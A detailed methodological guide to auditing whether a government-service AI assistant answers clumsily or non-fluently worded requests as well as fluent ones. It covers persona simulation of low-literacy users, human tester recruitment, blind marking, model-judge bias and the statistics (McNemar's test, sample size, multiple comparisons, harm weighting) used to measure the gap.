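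Choosing the cleanest searches from a large batch removed almost all the flagged terms. But the test compared the models' words with those that 263 people had already used, so it needs human requests to begin with. Models are useful for producing many strict paraphrases, but a set of unassisted requests has to start with ones written by people.

### Checking that the requests are equivalent

Software can catch the simplest errors. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a check that rejects any rewording whose numbers differ from the original's. This would catch £13 changed to £30, but it would also reject "thirteen pounds", so a person would have to approve that wording.

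After that, two people should read each request without seeing the case file, the original wording or each other's notes. They write down what the person is asking and every fact the person has stated. Many researchers instead show readers both versions and ask whether they mean the same thing. That is quicker, but a reader who has just seen the clear version knows what the clumsy one is supposed to mean and may not notice that its wording doesn't convey that meaning.

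Someone else then compares both sets of notes with the case file. The instructions in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) make a good checklist. Under them, a rewording changes the meaning if it adds or removes a "not", alters a number, a name or a relevant tense, turns "may" into "must", reverses a comparison, swaps who did what to whom, or leaves out or weakens part of the claim. Differences in style and word order don't count. In Elena's case, swapping her earnings with her husband's would matter, because each parent has to meet the minimum.

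If both readers recover the same question and facts, the request counts as a strict paraphrase. If both miss the same fact, the wording no longer conveys it, and the auditor should either rewrite the request or move it to the group with missing facts.

When the readers disagree, a third person consults the case file and decides. Suppose the speech-to-text version had ended with "nursery feeds" instead of "childcare costs". One reader might write that the mother wants help paying for nursery, and the other that she is asking about meals there. That request is ambiguous, so an assistant that asks what she means has not made an error.

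Most disagreements are less serious. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that three people judged 328 reworded instructions for AI agents and split on 39. On review, 30 of the 39 were equivalent, eight were ambiguous, and one changed the meaning because it replaced "fork" with "tine".

Ambiguous requests, on which readers disagree, should stay in the set as a separate group with their own results. Discarding them would be simpler, and Faghih and colleagues kept only the rewordings that all their judges accepted. That suits a study of phrasing sensitivity, but in an audit for articulacy advantage it would remove many of the clumsiest requests and make the assistant look fairer than it is.

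The readers should be people. Ma and colleagues asked people and models to judge whether a searcher would already know a given term. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.79 but with people at only 0.21 to 0.37. Judging equivalence is a different task, but the result suggests that a second model is a poor check on the first, because both are likely to make the same mistakes.

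Human checks are affordable. Volunteers in *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) judged 200 pairs of sentences in an hour or less, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* puts the price for the same number at $125 to $200. Writing down what each request means takes longer than ticking a box, so an audit should budget for several times these amounts.

### Freezing the set

The auditor should write and check every wording before testing any of them on the assistant. Anyone who has already seen the assistant fail on a request will find it hard to judge fairly whether that request was clear. Marcuzzi and colleagues generated all their variants in advance so that every model received identical text.

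The frozen file should record who or what wrote each request, whether anyone corrected it, and how the readers judged it. If an official rule changes, the auditor updates the answer and notes the date, or withdraws the case. The supplier shouldn't see the full set, because it could adjust the assistant to handle those requests without helping anyone who words things differently. A few sample cases are enough to show the supplier what the audit involves.

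## Simulating users with low literacy or limited English

A fixed set of requests tests only the assistant's first reply. If the assistant responds to Elena's shortest request by asking what she and her husband earn, the test ends before she answers, even though the outcome depends on whether she understands the question and what she writes back. A *persona*, a language model instructed to write as a certain kind of user, can continue the conversation and simulate someone who supplies a missing fact, misunderstands an answer, or gives up.

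Zhou and colleagues limited their FABLE experiment to first replies partly because realistic conversations are hard to simulate. Personas tend to be more helpful, more talkative and better informed than the people they represent. Careful instructions reduce these faults, but measuring the reduction requires a comparison with real people.

### Writing the instructions

One template in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) prompts the model to write the user's next message from a goal, some demographic details, a writing style and the conversation so far. The conversation ends only when the user's goal is satisfied, so a confused user can't leave. An audit needs more detail, as in this specification for Elena.

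| Part | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Goal | You want help paying for nursery for your daughter, who is two. |
| What you know | You live in Leeds. You work 20 hours a week in a bakery for £13 an hour. Your husband earns £30,000 a year. You do not get Universal Credit. |
| What you don't know | You have not heard of any childcare scheme. You don't know that earnings matter. You have never added up three months' pay. |
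| How you write | Use at most 12 words a message and only common words. Make the kinds of mistake in the attached examples. Never change a number. |
| What you volunteer | Your first message gives your daughter's age and says that you both work. Give any other fact only when the assistant asks for it. |
| What you take in | You see the first 60 words of each reply. If you don't know a word, ask about it once, then guess. |
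| When you stop | Stop when you think you have an answer, after two replies in a row that you can't use, or after eight messages. |
| Final task | Say what you will apply for and what you will do next. |

The "what you know" row comes from the case file, but the persona must not receive the correct answer, the rules or the names of the schemes. The model may have learned all of these in training, and telling it that Elena hasn't heard of them doesn't remove that knowledge.

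To vary a persona's writing style, an auditor can set each of FABLE's five qualities separately. A persona can then have weak grammar but put things in a sensible order, as many educated newcomers do. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which simulates people who have read false health claims, also has separate settings for health literacy and for how firmly the user believes the claim. At the lowest level of health literacy, the model uses short, everyday wording and focuses on practical concerns. Separate settings for literacy and trust would also suit tests of a public service, since low literacy doesn't make a person more or less trusting of an official chatbot.

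A native speaker with low literacy needs a different specification from Elena's. He might know the term "Universal Credit" from years of claims, write long sentences the way he would say them, misspell common words, and stop reading after a few lines.

Software should enforce the stopping rule, because models are bad at judging when to end a conversation. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, asked nine models either to write a real person's next message to a chatbot or to end the conversation. The models continued between 87% and 99% of the time, and they predicted which conversations would end less accurately than a coin toss. Telling a model when to quit may not be enough. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a shopping simulator that was told to quit if it became too annoyed but still behaved unrealistically. Software can also cut each reply to 60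 words before the persona receives it, which is more reliable than asking a model to ignore text it has already processed. The 60-word and eight-message limits are placeholders until the auditor has watched real people.

The final task shows what the persona took from the conversation. As a control, the auditor should also give the task to a persona that has had no conversation. If that persona names Tax-Free Childcare too, a correct answer after a conversation is weak evidence that the assistant helped.

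### A sample conversation

Suppose the persona opens with "daughter 2 year. me and husband work. goverment pay nursery?" The assistant asks whether each parent expects to earn at least £2,643.68 over the next three months. The persona replies "not know. i work 20 hour". The assistant then asks for her hourly pay and her husband's salary, and she answers "13 pound. husband 30000 year". It asks about Universal Credit, and she says no.

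The assistant now has enough information and gives a 180-word answer saying that the family appears to qualify for two schemes, subject to immigration status. The answer starts with the 30 free hours and introduces Tax-Free Childcare in the third paragraph. The persona replies "ok thank you" and ends the conversation. In the final task, the persona says it will apply for "30 hour free nursery" and mentions nothing else.

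A person marking the transcript would find every fact correct and both schemes mentioned, but the final task shows that Elena would have missed one of them. It also shows that the assistant opened with a badly designed question, asking her for a three-month total when she knew only her hours and hourly pay.

### How personas go wrong

A model told to write badly may produce misspellings that no person would make, such as "gxvernment", and repeat them in every message. Schmidtová and colleagues based most of their artificial spelling mistakes on research into how people misspell, for example by confusing certain letters, swapping vowels or guessing from the sound. For comparison, they also replaced letters at random, and these random errors damaged translations the most. A persona with unrealistic misspellings could therefore make an assistant look more biased than it is. Copying mistakes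 from real messages avoids this problem.

The opposite error occurs when the model uses knowledge that the person it is playing would lack. Asked about three months' earnings, it can multiply £260 by 13 and answer yes, and it may then ask a follow-up question that a confused person wouldn't think of. In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Panda (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a standard test of chart reading while it played people with low, medium and high skill. When the charts were shown as images, the low-skill persona got 75% of the questions right, the same as the high-skill persona and more than the model scored with no persona (69%). People averaged about 65%.

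The low-skill persona's instructions described it as not knowing terms like "correlation", but it still answered 93% of the correlation questions correctly, compared with 73% for people. The study covers one model and one skill, chart reading, which differs from reading a letter about benefits. But it suggests that describing a persona as having low ability may change how it sounds without changing what it can do.

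Stereotyping is harder to spot, because stereotyped messages may look convincing. Panda warns that a persona with poor chart-reading skills may write like someone with little schooling, although chart-reading skill and schooling are only weakly related. An auditor who asks for "a migrant with poor English" could likewise get a simulated user who is also confused, apologetic and poor. It is safer to specify only the behaviour and leave out nationality and education. One broad "non-native" persona isn't enough, because people's first languages affect how they phrase things. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers in Middle Eastern countries, who often word requests differently from native speakers in the United States.

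Simulated users may also drift from their assigned personas. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists wordiness, slipping out of role and losing track of the goal as known faults, and *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that simulators which rely on instructions alone have trouble keeping to a profile. Software can reject a message that is too long or uses a word outside the permitted list, but a person should read a sample of complete conversations to catch the other faults.

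Small changes to the description may also matter. Panda argues that a model will behave differently when given "difficulty reading charts" than when given "a third-grade reading level", even if the author means the same thing by both. Someone who tried several descriptions could pick the one that gave the most convenient gap, so the auditor should settle on the description before testing any assistant.

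### How closely simulated users match real ones

Ivey and colleagues used 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style to compare simulated messages with what real people wrote at the same point in 2,000 English conversations. The match was weak. People who attempted the same task matched the grammar more closely but did no better on wording, meaning or style. Guessing a stranger's next message is hard for anyone, so a weak match alone does not show that simulated users are unrealistic.

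In a further analysis of 100,000 conversations, the simulations were closest when the real person wrote politely and at length. They were worse when the person made typing errors, and writing with such errors is what an audit of this sort most needs to reproduce. All nine models were open-weight and from 2024 or earlier.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, avoided the guessing problem by comparing whole groups of conversations. They took 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, had simulated users attempt the same tasks, and compared the two sets on eight features, including length, errors, emotion, knowledge and personal details. Real people wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user, and giving it a persona suited to the task raised this to 2,102. With the persona, it wrote about 300 words a message,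 compared with 21 for real people.

Most simulated users also made far fewer errors than real ones. GPT-5.2 without a detailed persona came close to the human error rate, so newer models may be able to match that rate even when they get the length badly wrong. Simulated users also revealed more about their relationships, past and plans than real users did. Since Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that a short biography can change a model's answers, an auditor should check that simulated users aren't adding biographical details unprompted.

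These differences affect how good an assistant seems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers of an airline or a shop, using the same 165 tasks and the same assistant. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, wrote a short message in 1% of its turns, while people did so in 29% of theirs. It was polite in 49% of its turns, and people were polite in 15%. Simulators often gave a name, an email address and an order number at once, where a real customer might give only a first name.

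The researchers combined their measures of behaviour, task success and satisfaction ratings into a score out of 100 for similarity to real users. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The researchers also wrote a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one attempt with one model, but it shows that correcting one fault can make others worse.

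Simulated users can distort an audit that compares groups if they overstate the assistant's performance more for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the mismatch between simulated and real users does vary between groups. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria used an assistant based on GPT-4o to complete shopping tasks such as returning an order. Among the Americans, it succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was nearly 19 percentage points.

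Across six levels of difficulty, success rates with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for African American English speakers. Part of both differences may come from the method. The researchers graded each task's difficulty by how often simulated users succeeded in five attempts, and tasks that failed or succeeded all five times by luck would look less extreme in any second test. That can't easily explain why the difference is so much larger for African American English speakers.

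Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with real people, but only 40% of those with simulated users. An audit that relies on personas would tend to find the assistant's mistakes but overlook misunderstandings. Every participant reported being at least proficient in English, so the study can't show how well personas stand in for people who aren't.

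A newer system, *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, August 2026), makes this kind of testing easy. It connects ready-made personas to surveys, chatbots or websites and collects the results in a common format. In the demonstration, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 50 personas for each application, including a medical chatbot, with a limit of eight turns. Afterwards, each persona filled in a form about how well the chatbot had met its needs.

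Human judges gave the personas high ratings for behaving consistently with their descriptions. But a stereotyped persona would also rate highly, because the test doesn't measure whether real people who fit the description behave that way. Liu, Wen and colleagues leave the comparison with real users to future work. The demonstration is better evidence that personas can reveal unmet needs than that they behave like real users. For example, simulated salon professionals gave lower ratings to a chatbot that recommended beauty products because they wanted ingredient details and trade supplies.

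According to *Flipping the Dialogue*, models trained on real users' messages simulate users better than assistants such as GPT-4o do. In Liu, Yun and colleagues' comparison, one such model, UserLM, came closer to people than most others in length and errors, though some of the real conversations came from the collection it was trained on. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found the reverse on customer-service tasks, where a version of UserLM scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. UserLM seems to write more like a person but follow a case file less well, and an audit needs a simulator that can do both.

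Some evidence suggests that simulators with personas can at least rank assistants in the right order. *MirrorBench* cites a study, SimulatorArena, in which simulators with user profiles ranked assistants much as people did. The study covered mathematics tutoring and document writing, neither of which resembles a benefits enquiry from someone who struggles to read.

### Recruiting and paying real testers

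Checking a persona starts with collecting a small set of conversations from real people. Online research platforms are a poor place to find adults with low literacy, because joining one requires reading and filling in forms. Recruitment was difficult even among proficient English speakers for Seshadri and colleagues, who found only 22 of the roughly 40 older speakers of African American English they wanted and had to rely on participants in Nigeria to recruit others.

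Auditors can recruit participants through adult-education colleges, literacy charities and advice charities, which already know suitable people. The auditor should pay both the participants and the organisation for their time. A tutor can explain the study aloud and suggest people based on the level of their course, which is a better guide to their ability than their qualifications. The invitation should say that the study tests a government service, not anyone's reading. People with low literacy and people with limited English need separate groups.

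Every participant should get the same fee, including those who stop early or write very little. Seshadri and colleagues paid a standard rate in all four countries and let people withdraw without penalty. Many participants may be claiming benefits, so the auditor should find out beforehand whether the fee could affect their benefits, and tell them. The test should also use invented cases so that nobody has to reveal their own finances.

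Each person hears or sees a case, as described for unassisted requests, then talks to the assistant until they choose to stop. A helper may operate the keyboard but mustn't suggest words. At the end, the participant says aloud what they would do next. Three cases each is probably enough, because proficient participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study took 35 to 40 minutes to complete four.

With 20 people in a group and three cases each, the auditor has 60 conversations. If about half succeed, the margin of error on the success rate is about 13 percentage points, and it may be wider because each person contributes three conversations. This check can therefore detect only large errors in a persona.

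### Comparing personas with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using separate human conversations to improve a simulator and to test it. The auditor should therefore divide the participants in two, take the persona's example mistakes from one half, and keep the other half for the comparison. Dividing the messages instead of the participants would put the same person's habits in both halves and make the persona look better than it is.

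The personas then attempt the same cases with the same assistant. The auditor compares three things:

- the types of error per 100 words, such as misspellings, missing words and wrong verb forms
- the length of messages, including how many are very short
- the facts missing from the first message, and those still missing at the end

When comparing personas with real participants, the spread of a measure such as message length matters as much as the average. If half the real participants write four words and half write forty, a persona that always writes 22 matches the average but none of the participants. Omitted facts deserve the most attention. If 6 of 30 real participants mention their earnings in the first message but 21 of 30 personas do, the simulation obscures the problem that the audit is looking for. The auditor should then tighten the rule on volunteering facts and check the personas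 again, using people whose messages did not inform the change.

The last comparison is whether people and personas rank the assistants in the same order. With two assistants, the rankings will match by chance half the time, and with three, one time in six. Adding older versions, or a version with clarifying questions switched off, makes agreement more convincing, because the chance of a match falls to 1 in 120 with five systems.

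The auditor should rank the assistants by the gap between groups as well as by overall success, because the audit is about that gap. Suppose an assistant succeeds with 80% of fluent people and 55% of people with low literacy, a gap of 25 points. If the personas overstate success by 5 points for the fluent group and by 20 for the other, the audit will report 85% and 75%, a gap of only 10 points. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that unequal errors of this kind are a real danger.

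Running each persona on several models also helps. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, changing only the model that played the user moved the assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests that testing across several simulators can be a practical substitute for some human testing. That is reasonable while a service is under development, but the simulators may all have the same fault, such as showing too much knowledge.

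### Conclusions that don't need the human check

An auditor who skips the comparison with people can still use personas to find faults. If an assistant never asks about earnings, or sends Elena back to the same page three times, the transcript shows the fault whether the user was simulated or real. A failure is especially informative when the persona was patient and gave clear facts, because a real user would be unlikely to do better. Panda considers such personas suitable for early design work, piloting a test and deciding what to examine with real participants, but not for a final evaluation or for assessing accessibility.

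An unchecked audit can't show how much worse the service is for people with low literacy, or that it treats them equally. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, show how to word such a result. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite medical exam questions in several styles, and a smaller model answered 82.4% correctly in the "low literacy" style and 83.4% when the original question came with expert instructions on how to reason. They describe this as a comparison of synthetic styles, not a measure of what real populations experience. The rewrites also kept every clinical fact and all the answer choices, which a person with low literacy would not provide when describing an illness. A department with similar results could report that its assistant copes with simplified wording, but would still have to test it with people who struggle to read and write before saying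 that it works for them.

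## Scoring the answers and calculating the gap

The auditor should decide what counts as a good answer before reading any replies, because it is tempting to relax a rule after seeing a favoured system break it. The table lists five things to record about each reply.

| Measure | Question for the marker | Example of a failure in Elena's case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Does every statement that affects the decision match the official rules? | The reply says that Tax-Free Childcare has no upper income limit |
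| Complete for this person | Does it cover everything this person can claim or must do? | It mentions the 30 free hours but not Tax-Free Childcare |
| Answered or declined | Did the assistant answer, ask for a fact it needed, or decline? | It says it can't help with nursery fees |
| Readable | Can someone from the group in question say what the reply told them? | The reader thinks the free hours last all year |
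| Right next step | What does the person plan to do afterwards? | She plans to apply for only one scheme |

The first three make up the main score. A reply is *right* if it is correct, complete and not a refusal. If the request leaves out a fact that decides the case, the right reply is the one described in the case file, such as a question about earnings. Asking a good question doesn't ensure that the person gets the right help, so the auditor should score finished conversations separately, by whether the person ends with the right next step.

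Readability and next steps also need separate scores, because both depend on the reader. Software can estimate reading ease from the length of words and sentences, as Zhou and colleagues did, but it can't predict whether someone will miss a scheme that first appears in the third paragraph. The auditor needs real participants to test that, or personas that have passed the comparison with people.

### Marking without seeing the request

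Markers should compare each answer with the case file without seeing the request, because someone who has just read "goverment pay nursery?" might expect little and forgive a vague reply. The auditor therefore removes the requests, gives every answer a random number and shuffles together the answers to different wordings.

Markers still need to know which facts the person supplied, because the assistant should ask about earnings only if the request left them out. A neutral note is enough, such as "Stated: child aged two, both parents work. Not stated: earnings, benefits." Some answers will still reveal the wording, for example by repeating a phrase from it. The auditor can ask markers to guess the wording behind a sample of answers, to see how often they are right.

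Ideally, two people mark each answer independently and a third settles disagreements. But 120 case files in three wordings, with five runs of each, produce 1,800 answers. At three minutes an answer, each marker would need 90 hours, so most audits will need a model judge to mark most of the answers and people to check a sample.

### How model judges go wrong

A model judge should receive the same material as a human marker, along with specific questions such as "Does the reply say that the family appears to qualify for Tax-Free Childcare?" General ratings are less suitable. Zhou and colleagues asked their judge to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and detail, which makes sense for stories and emails, but an answer about benefits doesn't need to be creative. Even two people who gave overall ratings to the same replies had an agreement score of only 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

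If the judge sees the request, the wording can affect the score. The judge may misread a clumsy request the same way the assistant did and pass a wrong answer, which hides a gap. The judge can also create a false gap by rewarding fluency, because polished requests tend to get polished replies.

There is indirect evidence that the request influences judges. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges chose between an answer in English and one in another language. Most favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but only some still almost always chose it when the question was in the other language.

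A judge that can't see the request still has preferences about the answers themselves. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists preferences for long answers, a polite or emotional tone, and references to authorities, even invented ones. It also warns that judges can overlook factual errors. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports a further problem for services that answer in several languages. Judges' marks for identical content differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the language. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew tended to score high and Western European languages low, so the bias doesn't simply favour dominant languages.

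Judges can also give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority verdict of three runs matched human marks better than a single run typically did. Turning off the randomness in the judge's output made its verdicts repeatable but less accurate.

Even a judge that treats every wording alike will distort the gap if it makes mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for the effect on accuracy:

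measured accuracy = (true accuracy × share of right answers that the judge passes) + (true error rate × share of wrong answers that the judge passes)

Suppose 84.2% of answers to fluent requests and 70.8% of answers to low-literacy requests are correct, a gap of 13.3 points before rounding. A judge that passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones would mark 83.1% and 73.1% as correct, reducing the measured gap to 10 points.

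If the judge's mistakes depend on how requests are worded, the audit can show a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose the assistant answers 80% of fluent requests and 80% of clumsy ones correctly, and the judge passes every right answer. If the judge also passes 40% of the wrong answers to fluent requests but only 10% of the wrong answers to clumsy ones, the measured accuracy will be 88% for fluent requests and 82% for clumsy ones.

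People should therefore mark a random sample of answers from each wording. The auditor can then estimate the judge's error rates for each wording and reverse the formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this correction and a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in both the main test and the human-marked sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human marks are wrong, the estimated error rates show only how often the judge agrees with the marker.

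### The two formulas and a worked audit

Three counts are enough to calculate the flip rate and the directional gap. Let *n* be the number of case files, *b* the number the assistant gets right only in the fluent wording, and *c* the number it gets right only in the other wording.

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) ÷ *n*

directional gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

A hypothetical audit has 120 case files. Each file pairs a fluently worded request with one that a person with low literacy made without help. The auditor sends every request five times and scores it as right if at least three of the answers are right.

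| | Low-literacy wording right | Low-literacy wording wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent wording right | 81 | 20 | 101 |
| Fluent wording wrong | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Total | 85 | 35 | 120 |

The assistant is right for 101 of the 120 fluent requests (84.2%) and 85 of the 120 low-literacy ones (70.8%). The result differs in 24 case files, so the flip rate is 20%. In 20 of those files the assistant is right only for the fluent request, and in the other 4 it is right only for the low-literacy one. The directional gap is 20 minus 4, divided by 120, or 13.3 percentage points. These figures don't show why the 20 low-literacy requests failed.

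### Could the gap be chance?

A different set of 120 case files would give a somewhat different gap. To judge whether chance alone could plausibly produce 13.3 points, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which compares two sets of right-or-wrong results in matched pairs. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, give sentences in two slightly different wordings as an example of material that suits a paired design. The exact version of the test has four steps:

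1. Set aside the 96 case files in which both wordings had the same result. The 81 successes add equally to both scores and the 15 failures add to neither, so they can't contribute to the difference.
2. Assume that neither wording has an advantage. Each of the other 24 case files is then equally likely to favour either wording, like the toss of a fair coin.
3. Count the ways in which 24 tosses could split at least as unevenly as 20 to 4. Of 16,777,216 possible sequences, 12,951 contain four heads or fewer, and another 12,951 contain four tails or fewer.
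4. Divide 25,902 by 16,777,216. The answer, about 0.0015, is the *p-value*.

If fluent phrasing gave no advantage, a split this uneven would occur about once in 650 audits. That frequency is the p-value. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the assistant does better with the fluent requests, but the p-value is not the probability that the assistant is fair, and it doesn't measure the size of the gap.

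For the size, the auditor calculates a margin of error:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Here the margin of error is 1.96 × √(24 − 256 ÷ 120) ÷ 120, or 7.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5.7 to 21.0 points. If many auditors repeated the exercise with new case files, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true gap.

That percentage is slightly too high for small audits. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and used a similar approximation to calculate 95% intervals for a single accuracy score. Only 92.5% of those intervals contained the true score. The ends of the interval in the worked audit are therefore approximate, but they are far enough from zero that the conclusion still holds.

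Statisticians disagree about which version of McNemar's test is best. Düvel and Kopiez prefer the exact version to the usual approximation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios and found the exact one too cautious. Its false alarm rate averaged only 2%, when up to 5% was allowed, so it would miss more real differences. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which gives the observed split half as much weight.

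In the worked audit, the mid-p version gives 0.0009, so the choice of version makes no difference. It can matter in a borderline case, so the auditor should choose in advance. For one study of 161 cancer patients, Fagerland and colleagues calculated 0.053 with the exact version and 0.035 with mid-p, on either side of the customary 0.05 limit.

### Sensitivity without an advantage

The audit also includes a second fluent wording of each case file as a control.

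| | Fluent against low-literacy | Fluent against second fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first fluent wording right | 20 | 7 |
| Only the other wording right | 4 | 6 |
| Flip rate | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Directional gap | 13.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 5.7 to 21.0 | −5.1 to 6.7 |
| Exact p-value | 0.0015 | 1.0 |

Replacing one fluent wording with another changed the result in 13 case files, so the assistant is sensitive to phrasing. But seven changes favoured one wording and six the other, the most even split possible, so there is no sign that people who used one wording would do better on average than people who used the other. The interval still allows a gap of several points either way, so the control doesn't prove that the two wordings are equally good.

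*Compared to What?* (2026) shows how much this kind of control can matter. It found 14 statistically significant effects when it used reruns of the original request as the baseline, but 12 of them were not significant when it used ordinary paraphrases instead. The two tests also used different statistics, which may explain part of the change.

The assistant got 100 case files right in the control, which used a second fluent wording. That is 15 more than in the low-literacy wording, a gap of 12.5 points, so the main result doesn't depend on which of the two fluent wordings is used.

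### Running each request several times

An assistant may answer the same request differently each time. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 5.37% of results changed between two runs of the same items. The changes ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so an auditor has to measure this variation for the assistant under test. Running the first fluent wording five more times would show how much of the 10.8% flip rate occurs without any rewording.

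Taking a majority before applying McNemar's test is an established method. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) uses it with three runs. But a majority can hide a gap, because a citizen usually asks only once. Suppose an assistant always answers the fluent wording correctly and answers the clumsy one correctly four times in five. A clumsy writer has a 20% chance of a wrong answer, but the majority of five runs will be wrong only about 6% of the time. The auditor should therefore also report the share of right answers across all runs.

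*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the average for each question. In its example with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. However, extra runs can't make up for having too few questions.

The auditor also should not turn down the model's randomness to get steadier results, unless the live service uses the same setting. In one of Miller's examples, a model that is right 67% of the time at its normal setting scores 75% with no randomness. An audit at the lower setting would be testing a different service from the one citizens use.

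### How many case files a 5-point gap requires

The worked audit was large enough to detect a 13-point gap but would probably miss a small one. With a true gap of 5 points and a flip rate of 20%, an audit of 120 case files would find a significant difference only about one time in four.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two screening tests on the same patients. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, uses a formula that also works for an audit. With *f* for the expected flip rate and *g* for the gap, both as decimals, it is:

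number of case files = (1.96 × √*f* + 0.84 × √(*f* − *g*²))² ÷ *g*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. To detect a gap of 5 points with a flip rate of 20%, the auditor needs about 625 case files. If the flip rate is 10%, about 310 are enough, because less random variation obscures the gap. With 120 case files and a 20% flip rate, the auditor can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. The auditor can estimate the flip rate beforehand with a small pilot.

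These numbers assume that the case files are independent. Elena's file and the file of the mother who works eight hours a week depend on the same rules, so a single fault in the assistant could affect both. Requests by the same writer are also likely to reflect the same habits. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the margin of error three times as wide for a set of reading-comprehension questions, and nearly twice as wide for mathematics problems that each appeared in several languages. An audit with ten variations on each of 12 rules provides much less information than one with 120 different rules.

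### Several groups at once

An audit that compares several groups is more likely to raise a false alarm, meaning it finds a difference that does not exist. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair, which takes six tests. With a p-value limit of 0.05 for each test, 19.2% of the simulations produced at least one false alarm. Dividing the limit by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 4.2%.

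Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. Suppose an audit compares three groups with fluent writers and gets p-values of 0.0015 for people with low literacy, 0.03 for people with limited English and 0.04 for people who don't know the system. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 3 (0.017), the next with 0.05 ÷ 2 (0.025) and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Here the low-literacy result is significant, but the auditor stops at limited English because 0.03 is above 0.025. The third result doesn't count as significant either, even though 0.04 is below 0.05. The results for these last two groups are inconclusive, and a larger audit would be needed to settle them.

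The auditor should name the main comparisons before seeing any results. *JudgeSense* (2026) applies Holm's correction to its main comparisons and a looser limit to exploratory ones. A department could treat the three groups above as its main comparisons and use breakdowns by age or subject only to decide what to examine next.

### Weighting errors by frequency and harm

The 13.3-point gap is an average across the test set, where the mix of needs may differ from that in the real service. Suppose the 120 case files are split equally between finding forms, payments and deadlines, with gaps of 5, 15 and 20 points respectively. In the earlier example of service records, 70% of requests were about forms, 25% about payments and 5% about deadlines. Weighting the gaps by those shares gives an overall gap of about 8 points. The auditor should report both this weighted figure and the 20-point gap for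 deadlines.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* describes one rewording that led a model to put the right diagnosis in the wrong format, and another that led it to diagnose fluid in the lungs instead of chronic lung disease. A score that counted both simply as failures would not show that the second error matters more to the patient.

Before marking starts, officials and advice workers can agree on a weight for each type of error. For example, they might give 1 point to a refusal or an unhelpful answer and 5 points to a serious error, meaning an answer that could lose someone money or a claim. In the worked audit, the fluent wording produced 19 errors. If 4 were serious, it scores 35 points. The low-literacy wording produced 35 errors, and if 12 were serious, it scores 83 points. The low-literacy wording would then have 1.8 times as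 many errors but 2.4 times as much weighted harm.

The weights are a matter of judgement, so the auditor should try others. The harm ratio is 2.0 if a serious error counts for 2 points and 2.8 if it counts for 20. The group with low literacy does worse under every weighting. The auditor should also report the number of serious errors, 12 against 4, next to any weighted total, because that count doesn't depend on the weights.

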